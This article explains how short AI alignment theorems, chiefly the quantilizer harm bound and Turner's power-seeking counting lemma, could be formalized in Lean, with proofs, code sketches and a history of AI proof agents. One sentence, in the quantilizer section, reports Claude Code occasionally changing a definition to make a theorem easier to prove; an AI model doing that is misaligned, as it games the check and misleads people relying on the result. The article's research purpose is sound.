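# Short alignment theorems as first targets for machine-checked proof

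## What formalizing a theorem involves, and why small results are proposed first

AI alignment theory is the part of AI safety research that uses mathematics to study how idealized agents choose, when they cooperate, and how much damage they can do in pursuit of a goal. Most of its theorems exist only as prose, and readers check them by eye. Formalizing a theorem means writing its definitions, statement and proof in a language that a computer can check completely, using a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean 4, HOL4, HOL Light or Isabelle.

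Several alignment theorems have short proofs about finite or combinatorial objects. Others belong to large theories that rely on extensive advanced mathematics. One proposal is to formalize the short ones first, as cheap trials for the rest. Whether that makes sense depends partly on the theorems and partly on the price of formalization, which fell substantially during 2026.

### A theorem in Lean

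Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops it. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Here is a complete theorem of school algebra with its proof:

```lean
theorem double_product_le (a b : ℝ) :
    2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces a and b as arbitrary real numbers. Any assumptions about them would come next, before the colon, but this theorem needs none. The second line is the statement that 2ab is at most a² + b². Everything after `:=` is proof. The last line calls a tactic, which is a small program that searches for proofs. This one, `nlinarith`, searches for proofs of inequalities, and the hint it is given is that the square of a − b is never negative. Expanding (a − b)² ≥ 0 gives a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, and moving 2ab to the other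 side gives the claim.

The tactic produces a proof term, which is a complete record of the deduction. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that record. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) put the standard kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. Nothing outside the kernel has to be reliable. A tactic, a person or a language model may guess, because the kernel rejects the term that a wrong guess produces.

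An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place. Lean accepts the theorem provisionally and prints a warning, so a team can settle the statements of its lemmas before anyone proves them. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including `sorry` if any part of the proof is missing. A finished proof normally depends on at most three standard axioms. The first makes logically equivalent propositions equal. The second makes related elements equal once a mathematician has merged them into a single class, as 1/2 and 2/4 merge into one fraction. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection.

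The real numbers and the fact about squares in the example come from Mathlib, the main shared library of formalized mathematics for Lean 4. In March 2026 it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors, by Freer and Subramanian's count. Anyone formalizing a theorem has to build whatever it needs that Mathlib lacks.

### Invalid proofs and unfaithful statements

Changing the plus sign in the example to a minus makes the theorem false, because at a = b = 1 it would require 2 to be below 0. No tactics can then produce a proof that the kernel accepts, unless the kernel has a bug.

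In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the file exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed a week-old version of an independent checker because of a second, unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the report. By October, Lean 4.35.0 could recheck a development with four additional kernels, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency, relative to set theory. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it, as the kernel's author recounts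 in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

An easier way to get an invalid proof accepted requires no bug in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean accepted as a proof of Fermat's theorem. They relied on an option that accepts the result of compiled code without checking it, and the compiled code disagreed with Lean's logical definition of the same function. The list of axioms revealed the problem, because the option adds an axiom of its own. For a theorem a few pages long, a proof that uses no unexpected axioms and also passes a second kernel is therefore very unlikely to be invalid.

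The other kind of failure, an unfaithful formal statement, is harder to catch. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the informal theorem, and the kernel can't check this because it has no access to the informal theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that quantifies over the natural numbers without excluding zero, which is a natural number in Lean. The statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it compiles because Lean checks only that a statement is well formed.

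An error of that sort eventually shows up because every attempt at a proof fails. Errors that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If an author adds the assumptions 0 < a and a < 0 to the example above, no number satisfies both, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Default values cause subtler problems. Lean's libraries often give a function a value where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined; Freer and Subramanian cite the derivative, which Mathlib sets to 0 wherever none exists. Division by zero also gives 0, so a conditional probability written as a quotient becomes 0 when the condition has probability 0. Anyone who formalizes an argument about rare events has to watch for this.

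Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena points out that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not include a statement of the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper had a Lean file could easily have assumed that its main result had been machine-checked.

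A formal theorem's trusted base is the set of definitions and axioms a person must read to know what the theorem means. For the inequality above, this is a line of code plus Mathlib's real numbers, which many people have examined. It can be far larger: the AI company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that are mostly absent from Mathlib. According to Xena, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. That is decent evidence for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably leave the list incomplete and the theorem false. It is weaker evidence for a theorem about "power" or "agency", because several inequivalent definitions may each support a true theorem, and people disagree about which one captures the idea.

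### What makes a result elementary

Calling a result elementary can mean that its objects are finite, that its proof is short, or that it has few prerequisites, meaning that the proof uses little mathematics not already in the library. A result can have some of these properties without the others. The inequality above has a short proof and few prerequisites, yet it concerns the real numbers, of which there are infinitely many. The mismatch is much greater in harder cases.

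A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine and undo, and the finite simple groups are the pieces that make up all finite groups. The original proof of their classification ran to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and the formal version described in Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) takes about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

A short argument can also have prerequisites that take far more work to formalize than the argument itself. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, which characterizes the three-dimensional sphere, in 2002 and 2003. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) follows a book that invokes one classical fact about smooth structures in an opening footnote. Formalizing that fact and its supporting theory took about 650,000 lines. According to Freer and Subramanian, de Finetti's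 theorem on exchangeable random sequences needed over 43,000 lines of Lean because Mathlib lacked the necessary measure theory.

A theorem's prerequisites seem to be the best guide to how much work it will take to formalize. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested frontier models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources. The models received the informal proof and a formal target statement that mathematicians had audited, and had to supply everything in between. Their success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether they could construct the missing definitions and lemmas. These were advanced results, so the finding may not carry over exactly to a one-page bound, but anyone formalizing such a bound faces much the same problem if its definitions have not been formalized yet.

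### Five candidates and two heavier theories

Five groups of results come up as possible first targets.

- A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution over actions, and its basic theorem limits its expected harm to 1/q times that of the base distribution.
- Power-seeking theorems concern Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves through states step by step and collects rewards, and they give conditions under which most reward functions favour keeping options open.
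- A finite factored set is a finite set together with a way of writing its elements uniquely as combinations of independent coordinates, from which the theory derives notions of independence and of time.
- A Cartesian frame is a table giving the world that results from each pair of an agent's option and an environment's option, and the theory studies how such tables relate to one another.
- A modal agent is a program that chooses its action by a formula about what one can prove of its opponent's action, and two such programs can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without being copies of each other.

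Theorems about modal agents are the hardest to call elementary. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the best-known modal agent, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that its opponent cooperates with it. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P, and it follows in a few lines that two FairBots cooperate. But FairBot searches proofs of unlimited length, and a formal version has to represent provability, either by coding proofs as numbers or by using a logic that hides the coding.

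The more complex theories have the same general aims but depend on much more mathematics. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are market prices against which no efficient trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. Formalizing it would require a model of polynomial-time computation, a coding of sentences and proofs, a fixed-point theorem to set each day's prices, and a long series of arguments about limits. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision in which an agent's beliefs form a convex set of measures, instead of the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian theory, and the agent plans for the worst member of that set. Formalizing it would require measure theory, convex and functional analysis, and topology on spaces of measures before the first theorem about an agent's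 behaviour.

### What a pilot is supposed to deliver

A pilot is a small formalization done first to estimate the resources needed, test definitions and build reusable parts. The proposal is to formalize some of the five candidates before starting on either heavy theory. This should provide an estimate of the hours, money and code that formalizing alignment mathematics requires. It should also produce definitions that have been shown to work in a proof checker, a library that the next project can import, and a demonstration that a theorem from this field can be formalized from start to finish.

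The Poincaré project gives some idea of how realistic these hopes are, though it was a far larger project. The team began in May 2026 by formalizing background material from textbooks. Progress was slow and the code was disappointing, so in September the team started again from scratch with about 90 intermediate statements, which mathematicians reviewed as the work went along. The main phase then took just over two weeks. Zhang and colleagues still say they learned Lean and how to divide up the proof during the abandoned stage, which is the kind of learning a pilot is meant to provide.

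Definitions and statements in the same project improved under scrutiny. One step compared two families of curves, and the reviewers found that it needed an explicit surface joining them at the start, because an assumption about winding numbers that had seemed to guarantee such a surface did not. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record in the classification of finite simple groups, besides many misprints and dropped hypotheses. A two-page proof has fewer places where such problems can go unnoticed.

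Reusable parts are the least certain of the four, because a complete proof can still make a poor library. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic released its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a research artifact that it does not maintain. They regard their own code as unfinished until they have removed duplication and reorganized it. A pilot that ends as soon as the kernel accepts the theorem may leave little that others working on logical induction can use.

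One objection is that pilots bring little insight. Most people who have read the proof of the quantilizer bound already believe it. A formal proof would confirm that the bound follows from the definitions, but it would not show whether a real AI system behaves like a quantilizer or where a safe base distribution might come from.

### How proof agents changed the cost

Until recently, the strongest argument for starting with small results was that formalization took so much work. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers formalized a theorem of the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, took roughly eighteen months of sustained community effort. A human-led project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem had funding for five years.

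Proof agents, AI systems that write formal proofs and revise them in response to the checker's errors, changed this. In July 2025 Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad using Lean, a result that Lean FRO lists among its milestones. By May 2026 such systems were settling open questions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. In June the developers of Theo, the system introduced in *Beyond the Library* (2026), gave an average cost of about $5 for a problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They contrasted their approach with an earlier multi-agent project that had spent over $100,000 formalizing one textbook.

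Formal proofs of large theorems came next. In September 2026 Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives its size as 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, more than five times as much code as Mathlib. A formal proof of the Poincaré conjecture followed in October, at about 2.8 million lines. It cost roughly $25,000 for AI subscriptions and rented servers, or a little under a cent per line, excluding salaries. Axiom's agents finished formalizing the classification of finite simple groups later that month, after 24 days.

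Smaller efforts make a better comparison for alignment theory. Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents running on three consumer subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, November 2026) offers a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from material already in Mathlib. The central proofs of all five candidates are much shorter than that. Bulk formalization has also begun. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (December 2026) describes a collection across 42 repositories that still needs human review.

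Much of the remaining work is in that review. In *Turing Agent*, Hu (2026) tested a system built on two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on problems from theoretical computer science. Definitions in that field resemble those of alignment theory more than geometry's do. The system faithfully formalized about 57 to 62% of the problems. It also completed three formal verifications outstanding from OpenAI's October collection, one of which took about a hundred auxiliary claims. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an agent system that formalizes whole research papers. The system's output was corrected by hand before a corpus of 110,910 lines was released.

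Knowledge of the tools becomes outdated quickly. When Liehr and colleagues began formalizing their own papers in February and March 2026, they had to design special workflows, which had become largely unnecessary by November. Being able to read a Lean statement has remained more useful, and they expect it to matter more as the agents improve.

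## Quantilization: a bound that follows from one inequality

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). She was worried about agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility. If the utility function leaves out something people care about, such an agent may choose an action that scores well and does great harm. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

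A quantilizer also ranks actions by expected utility, but it picks at random among the good ones. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, for instance the probability that a person would take it. A q-quantilizer keeps the top fraction q of γ (the top 10% when q = 0.1) and picks from that part in proportion to γ. When q = 1, it imitates γ. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that have some probability under γ.

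### The bound and its proof

The top 10% is a share of probability, so it may contain one action or thousands. The quantilizer finds it by going down the ranking from the best action and adding up the values of γ until the total reaches q. An action above that point gets probability γ(a)/q, and an action below it gets 0. Often one action straddles the cut, and it gets only the part of its probability that fits, divided by q. The parts kept add up to q, so dividing by q makes them add up to 1.

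Write Q(a) for the resulting probability of action a. Whether a lies above, below or on the cut,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, measured as a cost that is never negative. The agent doesn't need to know c. Multiplying the inequality by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from γ, which completes the proof.

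Suppose γ assigns equal probability to 100 actions, one with cost 1000 and the rest with cost 0. The expected cost under γ is 10, so the bound for q = 0.1 is 100. If the action with cost 1000 ranks in the top ten, the quantilizer takes it with probability 0.1 and the expected cost is 100, which equals the bound. If it ranks lower, the expected cost is 0. A maximizer incurs a cost of 1000 whenever that action ranks first. With q = 0.105, only half of the eleventh action's probability under γ falls within the top q, so the quantilizer takes each of the ten best actions with probability about 0.095 and the eleventh with probability about 0.048.

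The proof multiplies an inequality by c(a), which requires c(a) to be non-negative, and the theorem is false without this assumption. If the costly action stays in the top ten but some action outside the top ten has a cost of −1000, a hidden benefit, then the base cost is 0. The quantilizer's expected cost is still 100, because it keeps the harmful action and drops the beneficial one that offset it. Taylor knew of this weakness. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

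Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out how much of the guarantee remains when actions can have hidden benefits. If no action's hidden benefit exceeds b, then c(a) + b is never negative, and applying the theorem to it adds b(1 − q)/q to the bound. For q = 0.1, this adds 9b. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only an agent that copies γ exactly has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits aren't, either maximizing or imitating γ gives a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

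### Optimality

The companion theorem is that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any distribution that meets this guarantee. If a distribution P over actions has expected cost at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function, then the expected utility of P is at most that of Q.

To prove it, first take the cost function that is 1 on a single action a and 0 elsewhere. The guarantee then becomes P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, so P obeys the same inequality as Q. Next, let U(a) be the expected utility of action a, let m be the utility at the cut, and consider the product

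(Q(a) − P(a)) · (U(a) − m).

Above the cut, Q(a) equals γ(a)/q, the largest value P(a) could have, so neither factor of (Q(a) − P(a))·(U(a) − m) is negative. Below the cut, Q(a) is 0, so neither factor is positive. At the cut, U(a) − m is 0. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its sum over all actions. Since Q and P each sum to 1, the terms containing m cancel, which leaves Σ Q(a)·U(a) ≥ Σ P(a)·U(a).

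The theorem also helps us choose q. Suppose we know only that the hidden cost averages at most k under γ. If a policy makes some action t times as likely as γ does, its expected cost could be as high as t·k, because that action may carry all the cost. The policy with the best guaranteed result is therefore a quantilizer, with q chosen to maximize expected utility minus k/q. In his forum post *when to use quantilization*, Carey points out that imitating γ is better when all actions have nearly the same utility, since a smaller q then raises the possible cost and adds almost no utility.

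### A formal version

Both theorems fit in a few lines of Lean. This sketch proves the first and leaves the second as `sorry`:

```lean
variable {A : Type*} [Fintype A]

structure IsDist (p : A → ℝ) : Prop where
  nonneg : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p a
  total  : ∑ a, p a = 1

structure IsQuantilizer (q : ℝ) (γ U Q : A → ℝ) : Prop where
  dist  : IsDist Q
  ratio : ∀ a, q * Q a ≤ γ a
  cut   : ∃ m : ℝ, ∀ a,
    (m < U a → q * Q a = γ a) ∧ (U a < m → Q a = 0)

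theorem cost_bound {q : ℝ} {γ U Q c : A → ℝ}
    (hQ : IsQuantilizer q γ U Q) (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
    q * ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ ∑ a, γ a * c a := by
  rw [Finset.mul_sum]
  exact Finset.sum_le_sum fun a _ => by
    nlinarith [mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right (hQ.ratio a) (hc a)]

theorem optimal {q : ℝ} {γ U Q P : A → ℝ} (hq : 0 < q)
    (hQ : IsQuantilizer q γ U Q) (hP : IsDist P)
    (safe : ∀ c : A → ℝ, (∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) →
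      q * ∑ a, P a * c a ≤ ∑ a, γ a * c a) :
    ∑ a, P a * U a ≤ ∑ a, Q a * U a := by
  sorry
```

`Fintype A` makes the set of actions finite. `IsDist` is the condition for a probability mass function, which is that its values are non-negative and sum to 1. Mathlib has its own type for these, `PMF`, but its values come from a number system without negatives, where subtraction stops at 0. The optimality proof subtracts freely, so real numbers are more convenient. The sketch also multiplies by q instead of dividing, which avoids Lean's convention that division by zero gives 0.

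When actions tie at utility m, the `cut` condition lets them share the remaining probability in any way that satisfies `ratio`. Several distributions can therefore count as the quantilizer, and by the optimality theorem they all have the same expected utility.

A definition in this style needs a third theorem, that a quantilizer exists whenever γ is a distribution and 0 < q ≤ 1. For q above 1, nothing satisfies the definition, so the other two theorems hold vacuously. To prove existence, let m be the highest utility such that actions with utility at least m have total base probability at least q. The quantilizer assigns probability γ(a)/q to each action a with utility above m and divides the remaining probability among the actions with utility exactly m, in proportion to γ. All three proofs would probably take about a hundred lines.

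Proving only the cost bound would be a poor test of the definition. The proof doesn't use U, so the bound also holds for an agent that picks from the *worst* fraction q. The optimality theorem, however, would fail if someone had reversed the ranking.

The published definitions and theorems contain small flaws that formalization would expose. Carey lists the actions in order of utility, with ties in any order, and gives the leftover probability to an action whose utility equals the threshold, but when there are ties, several actions can meet that condition. Suppose two tied actions have probability 1/2 each and q = 0.75. If the first one listed is chosen as the threshold action, it receives probability 1, although the ratio inequality limits it to 2/3. The definition works if the threshold action is the one at which the running total of probability, counted down from the best action, reaches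 q. Another of Carey's theorems says that a single hidden reward function makes expected performance minus infinity, which is impossible with finitely many actions and real-valued rewards. His proof establishes the weaker, correct claim that for any level, however low, some reward function reduces expected performance to that level.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) handles ties properly, by dividing the leftover probability in proportion to γ. Its threshold is the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the numbers M for which actions with utility above M have total probability at most q. For q = 1 every real number qualifies, so the infimum is minus infinity by the usual convention, but Lean defines the infimum of a set of reals with no lower bound as 0. A literal translation would put the threshold at 0, and an agent meant to imitate γ would never take an action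 with negative utility if better ones were available.

No machine-checked proof of either quantilizer theorem appears to be public. An undated funding proposal on Manifund, *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, lists quantilizers among its possible targets. The applicant would write definitions and statements by hand, having seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier, and would leave most proofs to AI systems. The applicant requested between $7,000 and $30,000 for a whole collection of results, and the page shows no bids.

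### Differential privacy, where the same proof is already formal

The nearest existing formalization is of differential privacy. A randomized procedure for answering questions about a database is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record makes no answer more than e^ε times as likely. This is the quantilizer's inequality with e^ε in place of 1/q, except that it also holds with the two distributions swapped. *Machine-Checked Finite Differential Privacy in Lean* proves the basic theory for finite sets of answers.

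Its post-processing theorem is almost the same as the cost bound. The theorem is that transforming an answer without looking at the database again cannot weaken its privacy. One proves it by multiplying the inequality for each answer by the probability that the transformation turns that answer into a given result z, then adding over all answers. This probability corresponds to the cost, and it too must be non-negative. The formalization includes a checked counterexample in which the theorem fails because of a single negative entry.

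It also exposed other side conditions that paper proofs tend to skip. The privacy inequality doesn't imply that the numbers involved form a probability distribution, so that needs its own proof, both initially and after each transformation. An inequality about single answers also has to be proved equivalent to one about sets of answers before they can be used interchangeably. A quantilizer formalization would involve the first condition, since it requires a proof that Q adds up to 1.

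AI systems have written proofs of this kind successfully in most attempts. In *An Auditable Harness for AI-Assisted Lean Formalization*, two models from the GPT-5 family made 24 attempts at six lemmas from finite differential privacy. Lean accepted 21 of the proofs, and no attempt changed the statement to be proved. One failed attempt used an invented lemma, and the other two had errors in tactics. The models had probably seen similar proofs in training. They have probably seen fewer about quantilizers, though the algebra is the same.

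Finite arguments like this can also support new research. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) includes a Lean proof of both its main theorems for arbitrary finite sets of records and queries. The proof covers normalization, privacy and explicit error bounds, and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Continuous action spaces

A robot that chooses a steering angle has infinitely many actions, and γ may give each single angle probability 0. The inequality must then be stated for sets of actions, as Q(S) ≤ γ(S)/q for every measurable set S, meaning every set to which the theory assigns a probability. Integrals replace the sums, and the utility and cost functions must be measurable.

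The cost bound still has a short proof, but the formal inequality can now be false if it uses Mathlib's usual integral for real-valued functions, which is 0 when the true integral is infinite or doesn't exist. If γ has infinite expected cost and Q happens to avoid the worst actions, the inequality could become "5 ≤ 0". Mathlib's integral for non-negative functions avoids this problem because it allows infinity as a value.

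Work on differential privacy gives an idea of the extra labour. *Privacy accounting εconomics* (2022) includes a Lean proof of a theorem about combining private procedures. A tactic proved many of the measurability conditions automatically, but others needed manual proofs, including an induction over the algorithm's steps. Writing the proof also exposed an error in an earlier version of the theorem that all the authors and reviewers had missed. Sato and Minamide (2025) built a measurable space of finite lists and the Laplace distribution for their Isabelle development, *Differential Privacy*. Proofs about running software take still more work. *SampCert*, described in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2025), has over 12,000 lines of Lean.

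Continuous spaces also make the guarantee more restrictive. If γ gives every single action probability 0, an agent that always picks one action has no bound, because that action could account for all the hidden cost. Carey notes that this rules out agents that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour.

### What the bound leaves out

The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe γ is. If sampling from γ causes a catastrophe one time in a thousand, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one with a probability of up to one in ten. An obvious source for γ is a generative model trained on human actions, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds little to such a model, since whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, because an agent that samples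 from the model needs about a hundred draws to find one action in the top 1%.

Repeated use weakens the bound quickly. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each of 20 rounds, γ is a fair coin, and only one sequence of presses does any harm. Under γ, that sequence has probability of about one in a million. A 0.5-quantilizer applied to each round separately may press the better-scoring button every time, and if those presses make up the harmful sequence, it is certain to produce that sequence. Each round at most doubles a probability, but 20 doublings multiply it by about a million. Quantilizing over whole sequences keeps the factor at 2. The factor also stays at 2 if we assume that the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each round, but that assumption excludes the kind of harm in this example. Under the same assumption, quantilization extends to Markov decision processes,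 and a polynomial-time algorithm computes the policy.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent that explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays in it. If the observed reward is false in a fraction r of the states, the best threshold is 1 − √r, which is 0.9 when r is 1%. The agent's average loss approaches zero as r does.

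Carey trained approximate quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks: a car between hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximized a flawed proxy. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Only the pinball game met the theorem's assumption about hidden rewards. The trained agents only approximated Q, so a formal proof about Q would not have covered them.

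Taylor's proposal offers some protection against agents that try to seize resources, provided that the base distribution γ makes plans to do so very unlikely. A uniform γ does not give this protection. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* treats quantilizers with a uniform γ, like maximizers, as decision rules that tend to favour whichever choice leaves more outcomes open.

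## Power-seeking theorems in finite decision processes

The idea that most goals favour keeping options open predates any proof of it. In 2008 Steve Omohundro suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power in pursuit of almost any goal. Critics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proves a version of the claim as theorems about Markov decision processes (MDPs). Its central argument takes half a page. The appendix of proofs has more than fifty numbered definitions and results, and much of it has little to do with that argument.

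### Options and POWER

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. It normally also has a reward for each state. Turner and colleagues leave the rewards out so they can vary the goal while holding the environment fixed.

In an example environment with six states, the agent first moves into a left or right passage. The left passage leads to a single end state, L, which the agent can never leave. In the right passage, the agent chooses between two end states, R1 and R2.

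A policy π assigns an action to each state. If the agent starts in state s and follows π, its visit distribution records how much time it spends in each state, counting a visit t steps ahead as γᵗ:

f(π, s) = Σₜ γᵗ · (probability of being in each state after t steps).

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, not a base distribution as before. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step. If r lists the reward of every state, the value of the policy is the dot product f · r, and the optimal value V\*(s) is the largest such product over all policies. An agent's options at s are therefore a finite set of vectors, and its goal determines which vector has the largest product.

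Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a distribution D over reward functions R,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining discounted total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the left passage has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw, and the right passage has POWER 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average.

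Empowerment, an older definition of power, measures how much information the agent's actions carry about the state n steps later. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues give an example where empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it doesn't settle on one value as n grows. POWER depends on D. If only L ever carries a reward under D, L has the most POWER of any state. The right passage therefore doesn't always have more POWER, which is why the results are about "most" reward functions.

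### Counting relabelled rewards

Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and so only about where it ends up. The end states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| L | R1 | R2 | Optimal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Right is optimal in four of the six orderings. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by permuting its rewards. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy the reverse inequality. Under this definition, "most" can mean exactly half.

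In general, let A and B be the sets of vectors available after going left and after going right. For a reward function r, let A(r) be the largest dot product of r with any vector in A, and define B(r) in the same way. Let φ be a relabelling that swaps some pairs of states, and suppose it maps every vector in A to a vector in B. In the example, φ swaps the two passages and swaps L with R1. The claim is that if A(r) > B(r), then B(φr) > A(φr), where φr is the reward function after the same swaps.

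Relabelling a vector and a reward function together leaves their dot product unchanged, so

B(φr) ≥ A(r) > B(r) ≥ A(φr).

The left inequality holds because B contains the relabelled copy of A, and that copy earns under φr exactly what A earns under r. The right inequality holds for the same reason with r and φr exchanged, since making the swaps twice changes nothing. The middle inequality is the assumption.

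So φ maps every reward function that favours left to one in the same orbit that favours right. It never maps two reward functions to the same one, because swapping back recovers the original. Each orbit therefore has at least as many members that favour right as favour left. The proof works for every γ below 1 and uses no probability beyond what is already in the vectors.

If the agent has actions besides left and right, then right can beat left without being optimal, so the theorem needs a further condition. In simple cases, φ must leave the set of remaining options unchanged.

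The counting lemma printed in the appendix is false as stated. It assumes the swapping property only for the distributions in a chosen collection, but draws a conclusion about their whole orbits. Suppose the collection contains only the first row of the table, and consider the claim that left does at least as well as right for most reward functions. The assumption applies only to distributions under which left does worse. Left does better in the first row, so the assumption holds vacuously, yet left wins only two of the six rows. The lemma becomes true if the collection contains every permutation of each of its members. The error is harmless because the collections to which Turner and colleagues apply the lemma meet this condition. The printed proof also gives an unnecessary reason why φ never maps two distributions to the same one, since this is true of every permutation. A proof in Lean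 would have required the missing assumption, but not the extra reason.

### What each theorem needs

| Result | Applies to | Mathematics beyond finite sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting lemma | single reward functions, γ below 1 | none, once the option vectors exist |
| More options give more POWER | distributions over reward functions | integrals and a change of variables |
| Strict versions of the results | continuous distributions | sets of probability zero, open sets |
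| POWER and optimality at γ = 0 or 1 | limiting discount rates | rational functions of γ, bounds on derivatives |
| Agents tend to end up in larger sets of end states or cycles | long-run average reward | long-run behaviour of Markov chains |

Only the counting lemma takes little work to formalize. The next result is that a state s has at least as much POWER as s′, for most distributions, if the options at s contain a relabelled copy of those at s′. The four-term chain of inequalities still works, but each term is now an expectation over reward functions, and one must also prove that relabelling both the options and the distribution leaves the expectation unchanged. Mathlib has the change-of-variables theorem needed for this. If the distribution is over finitely many reward functions, the integrals are sums and the theorem isn't needed.

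In the strict versions, if right has options that left cannot match, then right wins the count in at least one orbit. Here Turner and colleagues use continuous distributions, for which two different options have equal value with probability zero. They use the same fact to prove a finite result, that for every reward function at least one of the best options is non-dominated, meaning that it is the unique best option for some reward function. Their proof changes the rewards slightly to break ties, and uses measure theory to show that suitable changes exist. Linear algebra is enough to show this, because each pair of options rules out one hyperplane of directions, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the space, so some direction breaks every tie. Some of the paper's measure theory is therefore unnecessary, and a good formalization would start by looking for replacements like this one.

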